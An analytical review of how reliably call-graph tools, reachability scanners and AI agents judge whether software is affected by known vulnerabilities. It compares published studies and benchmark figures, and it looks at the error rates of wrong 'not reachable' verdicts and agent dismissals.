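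Eleven years later, users still can't easily tell what a tool has left out. Rafieian and colleagues sent reports of missing calls to the maintainers of three Java tools. WALA's maintainers replied that leaving out certain exception-related calls was a deliberate trade-off, which they agreed they should document more clearly. Soot's maintainers treated a similar omission as a bug and fixed it, but a user could not have told from the outside which omission was deliberate.

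Rafieian and colleagues also had AI agents add warnings to the tools' code at the points where the tools give up. They then ran the modified tools on eight programs they had not used to create the warnings. The warnings covered 23 of the 29 causes of missing calls that a separate analysis of those programs had found. Such warnings would help an analyst decide when to distrust a "not reachable" verdict. But the other six causes produced no warning, so the absence of warnings doesn't show that a call graph is complete. The researchers also didn't measure how many warnings were unnecessary.

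### What better precision costs

Pu and colleagues built VulTracer to remove false alarms from npm audit, npm's own scanner, which compares version numbers. A published version of an npm package never changes, so VulTracer can analyse each version once and store a graph of its internal calls with a description of its imports and exports. It can later join the stored graphs of an application and its libraries.

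VulTracer's developers tested it on 12 applications, for which npm audit raised 53 alarms. Their manual check found that 21 of the alarms were right and 32 were false. VulTracer kept all 21 correct alarms and only two of the false ones, which is the 94% reduction in false alarms reported in their abstract. This is a very good result, but 21 real cases, like the nine in Zhou and colleagues' sample, are too few to show that the tool rarely misses a real case.

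The call graphs were less complete. Pu and colleagues took seven projects whose tests run every line of the project's own code, and recorded the calls made. VulTracer found 84% of the calls within packages, on average, and 274 of the 421 calls between packages. It can miss a third of the calls between packages and still find every real case if there is usually another route to the vulnerable function, but there won't always be another route.

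A small library called co shows the trade-off. Jelly, the older tool in the comparison, found 99% of the recorded calls within the package but also reported 745 calls that the tests never made. VulTracer found 91% and reported no extra calls. Pu and colleagues count the 745 as mistakes, but some may be possible calls that the tests didn't trigger. Rafieian and colleagues warn against treating unobserved calls as impossible.

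Pu and colleagues then applied VulTracer to all of npm for 27 CVEs. On average, they found no path to the vulnerable code in 68.28% of the packages that a version check would flag, and they describe the alerts for these packages as "merely noise". Elsewhere they call their results a "conservative lower bound" on the number of affected packages, which would make 68.28% an upper bound on the noise.

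They also conclude that vulnerabilities rarely spread through more than a few packages, but this may be partly because VulTracer misses some calls. If a path crosses three package boundaries with a single call at each, and VulTracer has a 65% chance of finding each call, it finds the whole path a little over a quarter of the time. It probably misses fewer connections than this in practice, since packages often have several routes between them.

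One of VulTracer's results looks especially doubtful. Of 610 package versions that depend directly on gatsby-plugin-mdx, an add-on for the website framework Gatsby, VulTracer found none that called any of the add-on's functions. But developers normally enable Gatsby add-ons by listing them in a configuration file, and Gatsby then loads and runs them. VulTracer may have found no calls because it can't detect this kind of use.

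An analysis can also gain precision by examining the conditions along each path. An ordinary call graph records that one function may call another, but not under what conditions. It can therefore contain a path that no execution follows, such as one whose first call happens only in test mode and whose second happens only outside it.

A tool can avoid this by collecting the conditions on each path and checking whether any input satisfies them all. This is difficult when there are many paths, and a program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions in a row has about a billion.

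*Determining the Unreachable* (Feng et al., 2026) describes ConVReach, a tool that checks whether vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs are reachable. It combines static analysis with running the program. ConVReach splits the conditions that lead to a vulnerability into parts, checks separately whether each part is possible, and then combines the feasible paths. If one part is impossible, the tool can discard every path that needs it. But a path can still be impossible when each of its parts is possible, because the parts may conflict. For example, a file can be longer than 100 bytes or shorter than 50 bytes, but not both.

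On a collection based on 53 CVEs, ConVReach identified 59 of 61 reachable vulnerabilities and all 23 unreachable ones. If it reported the two it missed as unreachable, 2 of its 25 "unreachable" verdicts (8%) were wrong. With the same detection rates but only 8% of cases reachable, as in Zhou and colleagues' sample of alerts, about 0.3% of "unreachable" verdicts would be wrong.

ConVReach also needs far more time than VulTracer. Feng and colleagues allowed it 24 hours, and it had found nearly all the reachable cases after 12. VulTracer needed 174 minutes to analyse 506 packages in advance, and then 42 seconds to join the results. An analyst could spend 12 hours on a serious flaw in an important product, but probably not on every alert in a long queue.

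### When reachable code is still safe

Even a perfect reachability tool can't show whether an attacker can trigger a flaw in code that the program runs. Suppose the flaw in `decode` occurs only with images in an old format, and `show_image` rejects that format before it calls `decode`. The function is reachable, and a correct tool will report that, but no file can trigger the flaw. A more detailed call graph wouldn't change this, because the answer depends on the data that reaches the function.

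Tracing that data requires techniques such as taint tracking, which follows untrusted data through a program, or symbolic execution, which works out the inputs that lead to a given point. Pu and colleagues left both out because they would take too much computation to run on millions of packages.

VulTracer's count for lodash includes 11,574 package versions that call the vulnerable function, which builds text from a template. The same call appears in a package's graph whether the templates come only from its own developers or also from strangers. In the first case the package may be in no danger, but in the second it could let strangers run commands on the server.

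## How often are "not reachable" verdicts wrong?

If a tool reports that no execution can reach a function, and somebody then runs the program and sees the function run, the "not reachable" verdict was wrong. Running the program can't confirm a verdict, though, because a function that didn't run may only need an input, a setting or a network connection that nobody tried. A researcher who finds 20 wrong verdicts this way therefore knows only that there are at least 20.

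Researchers also use recorded runs to estimate a call graph's recall, but that estimate is less certain than a count of errors. Helm, Keidel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Total Recall?* how far off it can be. If the runs cover a share c of all the calls a program can make, and the graph contains a share r of the calls in those runs, the true recall lies between rc and 1 − (1 − r)c. With c = 80% and r = 90%, it is between 72% and 92%. In practice nobody knows c, because calculating it would require a complete list of the program's possible calls.

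### Two programs put to the test

In October 2026, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski checked "not reachable" verdicts by running two small Python programs, the terminal recorder asciinema and the subdomain finder Sublist3r. They built the call graphs with Joern, an open-source code analysis tool.

Joern's graph of asciinema contained a path to 11 of the program's 134 functions and no path to the other 123. The project's own integration script, which tries out the main commands, executed 86 of those 123. The researchers then added their own scenarios, such as uploading a recording to a stand-in for asciinema's server, reading settings from a configuration file and provoking errors. That brought the total to 113.

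At least 92% of the "not reachable" verdicts were wrong, or 70% if we count only the project's own script. The researchers call the script's count more conservative, because they wrote their own scenarios after seeing the verdicts and aimed some at particular functions. But all 113 errors still count, because "not reachable" covers unusual inputs too.

In Sublist3r, Joern found no path to 24 of 98 functions, but 19 of those 24 ran. The researchers had cut off the network, so every web search failed and the code that handles successful searches never ran. With a connection, they might have found more errors. A newer version of Joern gave the same negative verdicts for both programs.

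Some of these verdicts were about security warnings. The researchers' pipeline takes warnings from Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for risky patterns, and checks whether the program can reach the flagged code. Semgrep's security rules raised six warnings in the two programs, and the pipeline marked five of them "not reachable". All five were in functions that ran, two of them during the project's own script. A Semgrep warning is not a confirmed vulnerability, but these verdicts would have closed all five warnings without anyone looking at them.

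92% can't be taken as a typical error rate. The researchers started from five projects for which other people had made call graphs by hand, and ran two in which the hand-made graph and Joern's graph disagreed. In a third project, the two graphs agreed on all 23 negative verdicts, but they didn't run it because it needs trained models and data sets. They also tested only one call-graph builder. Following a second kind of link in Joern's data would have corrected at most 10 of the 123 verdicts in asciinema and none in Sublist3r.

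### Four missing calls

Most of asciinema's functions looked unreachable because of how the program starts its commands. In simplified form:

```
set_defaults(cmd=RecordCommand)   # remember which class to use
command = args.cmd(...)           # create an object of that class
command.execute()                 # run the command
```

Joern did not connect the last two lines to `RecordCommand`, so the code behind the command seemed to have no caller.

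To measure how much each missing call mattered, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski added the calls one at a time, each time choosing the one that made the most executed functions reachable. The first three restored the link to playback and recording and made 27 functions reachable. The fourth, a call to a function that the program passes as a default argument, made another 23 reachable. Those four calls corrected 50 of the 113 wrong verdicts, and correcting the other 63 took 46 more calls. In Sublist3r, a single call corrected 11 of the 19 wrong verdicts.

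The capitalization of a class name can affect whether Joern finds a call. In the two programs, Joern found all seven of the observed calls that create an object from a class whose name starts with a capital letter, but only two of the 11 for classes with lower-case names. Small test programs showed the same pattern, except where a file imported the lower-case class by name. Renaming a class could therefore change the verdict on everything the class calls without changing how the program behaves.

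### Hand-made graphs have gaps too

The hand-made graphs come from *PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021), where they were used to test the researchers' own call-graph tool. The researchers spent about ten hours on each project. For asciinema, their graph matches 66 of Joern's 123 "not reachable" verdicts, but 57 of those 66 functions ran. Checking Joern against the hand-made graph would therefore have counted all 66 verdicts as correct when at most nine were.

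Joern sometimes did better than the people who built the graph by hand. In Sublist3r, it reached 58 functions that the hand-made graph does not reach, and 41 of those functions ran.

Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a call. The asciinema graph lacks 34 of the 145 direct calls that the researchers observed between its functions. Twenty-two of the missing calls are property reads and `with` blocks, which run functions without an ordinary call, and Salis and colleagues may not have counted them. A difference in definition can't explain the gap for Sublist3r, where all 21 missing calls were ordinary calls to methods that a subclass had redefined.

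These gaps affect published scores too. According to Helm and colleagues, PyCG passes 92% of its small test programs but finds only about 70% of the calls in hand-made graphs of real projects. That 70% doesn't account for calls that both PyCG and the people who made the graphs missed.

### Measurements on more programs

Earlier studies covered many more programs, but they measured recall and didn't check individual verdicts. In *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020), Sui, Dietrich and colleagues ran the developers' tests and generated tests on 31 Java programs and recorded which methods ran. The median recall was 88.4%, so in a typical program the static analysis missed about one in nine of the methods that ran. Turning on support for reflection and similar features raised the median to 93.5%, but the analysis then failed to finish within six hours for 11 of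 the 31 programs.

Median recall was lower against the developers' tests (85.9%) than against the generated ones (90.4%), probably because the developers' tests made more use of features that are hard to analyse. Weak tests can therefore make a tool look better than it is. Only about a fifth of the missed methods belonged to the application or to third-party libraries, and the rest were in Java's own runtime, so the median doesn't measure recall for the libraries that most vulnerability alerts concern.

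Helm and colleagues object to using tests at all, because tests may start a program in places where no user would. They picked one realistic starting point for each of four Java programs. They ran each program from that point on files from public collections, files they had chosen or written themselves, and files from a fuzzer, which mutates inputs to reach new code. They compared eight implementations of standard call-graph algorithms.

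The results varied widely by program. On Jasml, a small tool for Java class files, seven implementations found every method that ran and the eighth found 99.5%. On the XML library Xerces, four of the eight produced an empty graph for the library's core. The program selects one Xerces class by name through reflection, and those four tools missed everything after that point. A scanner built on any of the four would have reported every vulnerability in the library's core as not reachable, even though the program was using the library.

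The simplest algorithm links each call to every class that could fit. On Batik, a graphics toolkit, its three implementations found between 92% and 98% of the methods that ran, but fewer than one in ten of the methods in their graphs ever ran. The most selective algorithm produced graphs about a tenth of the size but missed more than a third of the methods that ran.

Android apps are even harder to analyze. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 tools on 1,000 apps and found that, on average, the tools missed 61% of the methods that ran. One reason is that Android, like a web framework, calls many of an app's methods itself.

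The figure comes from the 126 apps that every tool managed to analyse, which were probably among the simplest. Each app was tested with only five minutes of random input, which executed 8% of its methods on average. Both limitations suggest that the true problem is worse. But the tools' developers had other goals, such as detecting data leaks or malware. Five of the teams replied to Samhi and colleagues. None was surprised, and none had set out to build a complete call graph. A commercial scanner designed to check whether vulnerabilities are reachable might do better.

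For Python, Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel (2024), in *DyPyBench*, ran the tests of 50 projects and compared the recorded calls with PyCG's call graphs. PyCG finished on 39 of the projects and found 49% of the calls. Of the called functions it missed, 59% were methods of Python's built-in types, such as the one that strips spaces from text, and roughly another 12% were mismatches because the two tools named the same function differently. Neither kind of miss is likely to hide a path to a vulnerable library. PyCG missed about 15% of all the called functions for other reasons.

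### Known vulnerabilities

All of these studies count ordinary functions and calls, but a supplier wants to know about vulnerable ones. Two earlier projects came closer to that question. *Beyond Metadata* (Ponta, Plate and Sabetta, 2018) describes the scanner now called Eclipse Steady, which combines static analysis with records of what the application does when it runs. By then, the software company SAP had used it for more than 250,000 scans of about 500 applications.

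Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite two results from that project. Static analysis alone would have missed 7.9% of the cases in which the application could reach vulnerable code, and 11.7% in a later study. Only the combination of methods found them. The causes included reflection and frameworks that call the application's code. The true share is probably higher, since both methods will have missed some paths.

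Steady's second method needs good tests, which public projects often lack. For that reason, *Does the Vulnerability Threaten Our Projects?* (2024) used only Steady's static analysis when it compared Steady with a newer tool on 1,045 Java projects.

*A Comparative Study of Vulnerability Reporting by Software Composition Analysis Tools* (Imtiaz, Thorn and Williams, 2021) examined OpenMRS, a web application for medical records made up of 44 projects. According to Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, the study found 11 alerts for which static analysis classified the library as unused, even though unit tests executed its vulnerable code. A unit test can call a function directly, so some of the 11 might involve code that the running application never reaches, which makes this evidence a little weaker.

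### Good recall, bad verdicts

Most "not reachable" verdicts in asciinema and Sublist3r were wrong, even though a tool can find nearly nine in ten of the methods that run, as in Sui and colleagues' study. This is partly because most functions in a small program run sooner or later, which leaves few correct "not reachable" verdicts to outnumber the wrong ones. In Sublist3r, Joern found a path to 51 of the 70 functions that ran, a recall of 73%. The 19 it missed made up 79% of its 24 "not reachable" verdicts.

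Vulnerability alerts are different, because most of them concern code that the application never uses. Suppose static analysis misses 11.7% of the reachable cases, the later figure for Steady, and correctly clears all the unreachable ones. If 8% of alerts are reachable, the same as the share of real alerts in Zhou and colleagues' sample, about 1% of the "not reachable" verdicts will be wrong, which is about the limit that the cost rule gives for M = 99A. If 29.3% are reachable, the same as the share of affected projects in Shi and colleagues' collection, 4.6% of the verdicts will be wrong, far above that limit.

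These estimates apply to a large batch of alerts from many products. They may not hold for a single product, because the errors aren't spread evenly across products.

A path to a vulnerable function is a chain of calls, and one missing call breaks it. Huang and colleagues found that PyCG's recall on six Python applications was 76% when they compared calls one by one. It fell to 61% when they followed chains of calls from the entry points, and to 48% when the chains continued into the libraries. The last measurement is the closest to what a reachability check does.

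Samhi and colleagues calculated that a tool that misses one method may also miss hundreds of others that can only be reached through it. Average recall over many programs hides such failures, because a tool with 100% recall on one program and 0% on another averages 50%. If a product starts all its features through a construct that the tool can't follow, as asciinema does, most of the product's "not reachable" verdicts could be wrong.

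### When "unknown" is the better answer

An "unknown" verdict keeps a finding open for a person to review. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski's pipeline gives it instead of "not reachable" when it finds any of five signs of an incomplete graph:

- The function has a private name, or a special name that Python calls implicitly.
- The finding concerns a class none of whose methods the graph reaches, or whose name suggests a role in a framework, such as "plugin".
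- The function has no links to any other function.
- Its file has fewer than one link for every two functions.
- The graph as a whole has almost no links.

The rule changed 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema to "unknown", and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r. It also changed five verdicts that the runs had not contradicted. The table shows the remaining verdicts.

| Program | "Not reachable" before the rule | Of these, executed | "Not reachable" after the rule | Of these, executed |
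|---|---|---|---|---|
| asciinema | 123 | 113 (92%) | 58 | 51 (88%) |
| Sublist3r | 24 | 19 (79%) | 7 | 4 (57%) |

The rule more than halved the number of wrong "not reachable" verdicts in asciinema, but the "not reachable" verdicts that remained were hardly more likely to be correct than before.

The rule caught none of the five wrongly cleared security findings. The code behind asciinema's commands has ordinary names and plenty of links nearby. The break in the call chain is several calls further up, where the program chooses a command, which the rule doesn't cover. Most of the rule's successes relied on function names. Without using names, it would have caught 14 of the wrong verdicts in asciinema and none in Sublist3r.

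It is also unclear how many correct verdicts the rule would change to "unknown". The runs left only 15 negative verdicts in the two programs uncontradicted, and some of those may be wrong too. The rule is useless for libraries. If every public function counts as an entry point, only functions with private names can be unreachable, and the rule changes all of those verdicts to "unknown".

### Warnings from inside the analyser

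In November 2026, Rafieian and colleagues had AI agents add warnings to three Java tools. These warnings don't have this blind spot, because they appear wherever the tool stops its analysis, however far that is from the function in question.

To find those places, an agent started with a call that had run but was missing from the tool's graph, read the code of both the program and the tool, and proposed a cause. The system accepted the explanation only if a probe in the running program detected the suspected pattern, a small test program reproduced the missing call, and a warning inserted into the tool appeared when the tool analysed that test program.

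The checks caught mistakes. In one case, the agent blamed reflection for a call that WALA had missed, but the probe did not confirm this. The agent then traced the problem to a lookup table whose contents WALA doesn't track, and that explanation passed the checks.

Agents explained 151 of the 1,459 missing calls one at a time, taking about half an hour on each, and the researchers' manual audit found all 151 causes correct. The system matched another 1,227 to a cause it had already confirmed and failed to resolve the remaining 81. When the researchers reanalysed 100 of the matched calls from scratch, 86 had the cause the system had assigned.

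The researchers used these groups to estimate what share of the missing calls the warnings would cover in programs not used to create the warnings. The estimates were 74% for WALA, 82% for Soot and 92% for OPAL. The WALA estimate is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across the test groups.

The estimates also leave out some important calls. Rafieian and colleagues excluded calls that start inside Java's standard library and methods that the Java runtime starts by itself. Sui and colleagues had found that calls started by the runtime were one of the main reasons static analysis misses methods.

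Rafieian and colleagues gave no figure for false alarms because, when a warning appears and the runs show no missing call, the runs may not have covered enough of the program to reveal one. They did find that some warnings were too general. A warning meant for code written outside Java can appear whenever the tool can't work out which object a call applies to, even when the cause is something else.

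An analyst who gets a warning can sometimes remove its cause. In 30 of 47 cases, a coding agent used the agents' reports to rewrite the program so that the missing call appeared in the graph and the program still passed its tests. In the other 17, the program needed a function that nothing could safely replace, or its behaviour depended on information available only at run time. The analyst then has to find another way to determine whether the missing call could lead to the vulnerable function.

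## How often do AI agents wrongly clear a system?

An AI agent can often continue an analysis past the point where a call-graph tool stops. It can open the configuration file that supplies a class name, look up which function an advisory concerns, and work out what a framework does with the code it receives. It can also misread any of these, or stop too early. To measure how often these errors lead an agent to wrongly clear a system, researchers need cases for which people have already worked out the right answer.

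Shi and colleagues published their 75 cases for this purpose in September 2026. The project is affected in 22 of them and not affected in 53. Five people labelled the cases, starting with the same 15, which they labelled independently. Their agreement on those 15, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.667, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then settled their differences, agreed on criteria and divided up the remaining cases. A second person reviewed every label. Reviewers confirmed 88.3% of the labels, and the group discussed the others until it agreed. Experienced people with half an hour per case therefore disagreed fairly often at first, so some of the agents' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels.

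The researchers tested nine models in three agent frameworks: Anthropic's models in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex, and five models with downloadable weights in OpenCode. Each agent had ten minutes per case and went through the collection three times. The agents could search the web, but the labels weren't online, and the researchers had removed each project's version history. They also checked whether GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had memorized the public discussions the cases came from. Neither model could reproduce any text it hadn't been given.

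### Similar scores, different mistakes

GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict in 89.3% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 88.4%. These were the two best scores, but the agents made different mistakes.

GPT-5.5 wrongly cleared six of the 22 affected cases, and about 10.5% of its negative verdicts were wrong. It found the other 16 affected cases (72.7%). Of its alarms, 88.7% were right, which works out at 16 right alarms and two false ones. The other 57 verdicts were negative, 51 of them for unaffected projects and six for affected ones.

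Claude Opus 4.6 missed an average of only 2.7 affected cases per run but raised six false alarms. About 5.4% of its "not affected" verdicts were wrong, roughly half GPT-5.5's share.

The table shows this calculation for all nine models, using the published averages. The last row is for an imaginary program that always answers "not affected".

| Model | Accuracy | Affected cases missed (of 22) | False alarms (of 53) | Negative verdicts that were wrong |
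|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4% | 2.7 | 6 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 6.0 | 2 | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.8% | 5.3 | 8 | 10.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.4% | 7.0 | 4 | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 7.0 | 5 | 12.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.8% | 7.3 | 5 | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.2% | 10.3 | 3 | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 71.1% | 10.0 | 4 | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.9% | 13.0 | 5 | 22.2% |
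| Always "not affected" | 70.7% | 22.0 | 0 | 29.3% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to how often an agent wrongly clears a system. The imaginary program misses every affected project, yet its accuracy is 70.7%, almost as high as that of MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5.4 mini is slightly more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but misses nearly twice as many affected projects.

Some of the misses may not be wrong clearances. Shi and colleagues counted a run as failed if it timed out or gave an answer outside their five labels, such as "uncertain". A failed run on an affected case counts as a miss, even though nobody would have closed the alert because of it. This matters most for MiniMax-M2.7, which timed out in 12% of its runs. It probably matters little for the two leading models. Each model's correct clearances and false alarms add up to all 53 unaffected cases, so none of those runs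 failed.

Which of the two leaders is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. GPT-5.5 makes 3.3 more misses and four fewer false alarms per run than Claude Opus 4.6, so Claude Opus 4.6 is better whenever a miss is more than 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, neither is good enough to close these cases alone. The mistakes of Claude Opus 4.6 would then be as bad as about 270 needless investigations, and those of GPT-5.5 as bad as about 596. Having a person investigate all 75 cases would result in only 53 needless investigations.

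A smaller share of the agents' negative verdicts would be wrong if fewer of the alerts were real. If 8% were real, as in Zhou and colleagues' sample, and the agents made each kind of mistake at the same rates, about 1.2% of the negative verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.4% of those from GPT-5.5 would be wrong, both still above the 1% limit. If only 1.2% of alerts were real, the rate Mir and colleagues found among Maven releases, both agents would be well below the limit.

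All of these rates come from 22 affected projects. An agent that misses a quarter of affected projects on average would miss three or fewer out of 22 about one time in six, so the low figure for Claude Opus 4.6 may be partly luck. GPT-5.5's recall also varied between runs, with a standard deviation equal to two cases. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and Barsch and colleagues have tested some newer ones on their own cases.

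The labels also assume each project's documented or default settings, so they may not hold for a company that uses others.

Most of the errors were not due to project size. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did about as well on the largest third of the projects as on the others, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did noticeably worse on the largest ones. Changing the agent framework made less difference than changing the model. GPT-5.5 scored somewhat higher in Codex than in OpenCode but used more than twice as much text.

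### Scanners on the same cases

Shi and colleagues ran ordinary scanners on the same projects, counting a project as affected if the scanner reported the CVE. OSV-Scanner found 17 of the 22 affected projects but raised 45 false alarms, so it correctly cleared only eight of the 53 unaffected projects. Trivy found 13 and raised 37 false alarms.

A lack of alerts from the scanners wasn't reliable either. OSV-Scanner reported nothing for 13 projects, five of which were affected. Trivy reported nothing for 25, nine of which were affected. Both shares were higher than the 29.3% in the whole collection, so a team that used missing alerts to identify unaffected projects would have been wrong more often than if it had picked projects at random. The counts include a few projects that the scanners failed to analyse.

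Two tools that look for vulnerable functions could be tested only on the 30 Go cases, because only Go has reliable lists of those functions. The project was affected in seven of these cases. Without its reachability check, OSV-Scanner found all seven and raised 22 false alarms. With the check on, it raised 15 false alarms but missed one of the affected projects.

The Go project's own scanner, govulncheck, found only two of the seven affected projects. It must build a project before analysing it, and it built only 19 of the 30. The published percentages imply that, among those 19, it found two affected projects, missed one, raised seven false alarms and correctly cleared nine. It never analysed the other four affected projects, so its recall of 28.6% is mainly due to failed builds. Of the ten projects it cleared after analysis, one was affected.

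When a build fails, the error message gives an analyst a reason to look again. An agent that can't build a project can still read the source and give a verdict. That explains part of the agents' advantage, but it also means their verdicts may rest on less evidence than a successful build would provide.

The agents did far better overall than the reachability tools on these cases. Four of the agents averaged an F1 score of 81.3% on the Go projects, compared with 42.9% for OSV-Scanner with its reachability check and 25.0% for govulncheck. The F1 score combines recall with the share of alarms that are right. About 70% of the tools' false alarms concerned code that the human labellers considered unreachable. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to call-graph paths that no execution can follow.

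### A right verdict for a different reason

The agents also had to say why a project was not affected, and they were worse at this than at giving the verdict. GPT-5.5 gave both the right verdict and the expected reason in 78.2% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 76.4%.

Affected projects have only one possible label, so the whole drop comes from projects that an agent correctly cleared but for a reason other than the expected one. This happened in about eight of GPT-5.5's 51 correct clearances and about nine of Claude Opus 4.6's 47. Checking only the verdicts would miss these cases.

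The reason for a "not affected" verdict matters because it determines when somebody should check again. For example, Shi and colleagues label the workflow program Apache Airflow not affected by CVE-2023-47248 because a configuration setting disables the vulnerable behaviour by default. If an agent had reported instead that Airflow never calls the vulnerable code, the verdict would be the same, but an operator would have no reason to keep the default setting.

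Some of the unexpected reasons were also correct. GPT-5.5 often answered that an attack required a particular configuration when the label was "not reachable". The researchers reviewed the five such cases and found that both reasons applied in four. In those four, the vulnerable code was unreachable under the default settings, but another setting could activate the component that contained it. The agents had to give the first reason that applied from an ordered list, and "not reachable" comes before "requires configuration", so the benchmark scored GPT-5.5's answer as wrong. That answer is arguably more useful to an operator because it mentions the setting.

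Claude Opus 4.6 tended to err in the other direction on the same kind of case, reporting unreachable code as vulnerable.

Shi and colleagues conclude that agents are effective at deciding whether a project is affected but analyze too shallowly to explain why. The four cases with two valid reasons slightly weaken the claim about explanations. Calling the agents effective seems too generous for anyone who wants to close alerts automatically, since even the best agent missed about one affected project in eight.

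### Dismissing warnings from code scanners

Companies also use agents to filter warnings about an application's own code. A scanner searches the source for risky patterns, and an agent decides which warnings to dismiss. These warnings don't involve a CVE, but wrongly dismissing one has the same effect as wrongly clearing a system.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three agent frameworks, Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent, each with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat. All three models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by their developers. The main test used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. Of these, 1,415 contain a deliberate vulnerability and 1,325 only look as if they do.

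At least one of four scanners raised a false alarm on 98.3% of the safe programs. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent cut this rate to 6.3%, the best result in the comparison. The same model cut it to 23.0% with a single prompt and no tools.

The agent did better partly because it could open other files. One program falls back to an insecure encryption mode if its settings don't specify another. Without tools, the model assumed that the program used the fallback. The agent opened the settings file, found a secure mode there, and correctly dismissed the warning. Like many not-affected claims, this dismissal holds only as long as the settings don't change.

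The researchers then gave the same agent the vulnerable programs. It completed 1,411 of them and wrongly dismissed 314, or 22%, as false alarms. It had also correctly dismissed roughly 1,220 false alarms, so about one in five of its dismissals was wrong. That rate is high partly because half of the benchmark's programs are vulnerable. If only 8% of warnings were real, about 2% of the same agent's dismissals would be wrong.

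The mistakes were concentrated in a few kinds of weakness:

| Weakness | Real vulnerabilities dismissed |
|---|---|
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Trust boundary violation (mixing trusted and untrusted data) | 77.1% |
| Cookie without the "secure" setting | 50.0% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |

The first four rows account for 289 of the 314 wrong dismissals. In the benchmark's other seven categories, the agent dismissed about 2% of the real vulnerabilities.

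The difference makes sense. The agent can recognize an SQL injection by following an attacker's text through the code into a database query. Whether an old hashing method is a vulnerability depends on what the program uses it for and which standards apply. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent may have dismissed such warnings as matters of good practice, or assumed protections that did not exist. An average over all categories is therefore of little use to a team whose warnings mostly fall into one. The low rates for injection flaws may not carry over to large applications, because each test program is a single small web page handler.

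### Warnings from real projects

Xiong and Zhang also took 50 warnings that the scanner CodeQL had raised in real Java projects, and classified 31 as false alarms and 19 as real. Their abstract reports that the best agent identified up to 93.3% of the false alarms. That agent was GPT-5 in OpenHands, and the results table shows that it also dismissed real warnings. The table below converts the percentages into numbers of warnings. Some agents did not finish all 50.

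| Model and framework | False alarms dismissed | Real warnings dismissed | Dismissals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | 18 of 28 | 5 of 19 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 | 9% |
| DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 | 0% |
| DeepSeek Chat, no framework | 21 of 31 | 11 of 19 | 34% |

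GPT-5 dismissed nearly all of the false alarms, but also two-thirds of the real warnings. DeepSeek Chat, in the same framework, dismissed no real warnings but left 19 of the 31 false alarms for people to investigate. Its record on real warnings is weak evidence because there were only 19 of them, and an agent that dismisses 10% of real warnings would dismiss none of 19 about one time in seven. One person labelled 48 of the 50 warnings, which adds to the uncertainty.

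An agent can also avoid misses by raising alarms about flaws it wasn't asked to check. On the OWASP programs, DeepSeek Chat in SWE-agent flagged 145 safe programs that it had correctly dismissed without tools. Its explanations often concerned other problems, such as error messages that reveal too much, so it had gone from checking one warning to looking for any flaw. An analyst who saw only the verdict "real vulnerability" would not know that the alarm was about a different flaw.

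The results were much better on 50 warnings from five C and C++ projects. The researchers chose versions with fixes newer than Claude Sonnet 4's training data, so the model could not have memorized them. In SWE-agent, the model dismissed 21 of 22 false alarms and only one of 28 accurate warnings. But some warnings concerned matters such as unused variables, so an accurate warning did not necessarily indicate a vulnerability.

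The agent also did much better in this test when it could search for evidence itself. When the researchers gave the model all the files that the agent had opened, but in a single prompt, it identified only eight of the 22 false alarms. When they let the agent work in steps but confined it to one file, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%. All 26 of the verdicts that it no longer got right became "unknown", and it dismissed no accurate warnings. An "unknown" is a safer error than a wrong dismissal because it leaves the warning open.

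Xiong and Zhang advise against letting agents suppress warnings automatically, and recommend using the agents to support a person's decision. Their figures justify that advice for GPT-5 on the Java projects. They justify it less clearly for injection flaws, where the agent's miss rate on the benchmark was low.

### Keeping the warning when the model fails

In *QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026), the scanner Semgrep raises warnings and the model Qwen 3.5 Plus filters them in batches of 15 files. If the call to the model fails, times out or returns an answer that the software can't read, the system keeps every warning in the batch. The researchers call this "fail open", meaning that the findings stay open.

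The rule prevents a network fault from being counted as a clearance. Without it, a program that keeps only the warnings a model confirms would delete a whole batch of warnings whenever the model returned nothing. Of about 122 batches, 10 to 15 failed this way, mostly because of network problems.

The rule doesn't protect against a readable answer that is wrong. On the OWASP Benchmark, the filter removed 496 of Semgrep's 560 false alarms but also dismissed 40 of the 1,273 real vulnerabilities Semgrep had found, so about 7.5% of its dismissals were wrong. Since the system kept everything in the failed batches, all 40 must have come from calls that worked. The rule may not catch omissions either. When an answer is readable, the system keeps only the warnings marked as real, so a warning the model left out would presumably disappear too.

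With a reliable network, the model would probably have wrongly dismissed a few more than 40 vulnerabilities, because it had no chance to dismiss those in the failed batches, perhaps a tenth of the total. Ameen and colleagues argue that the failures make their results conservative, since the failed batches kept false alarms that the model might have removed. That is true of the false alarms, but the results understate the misses.

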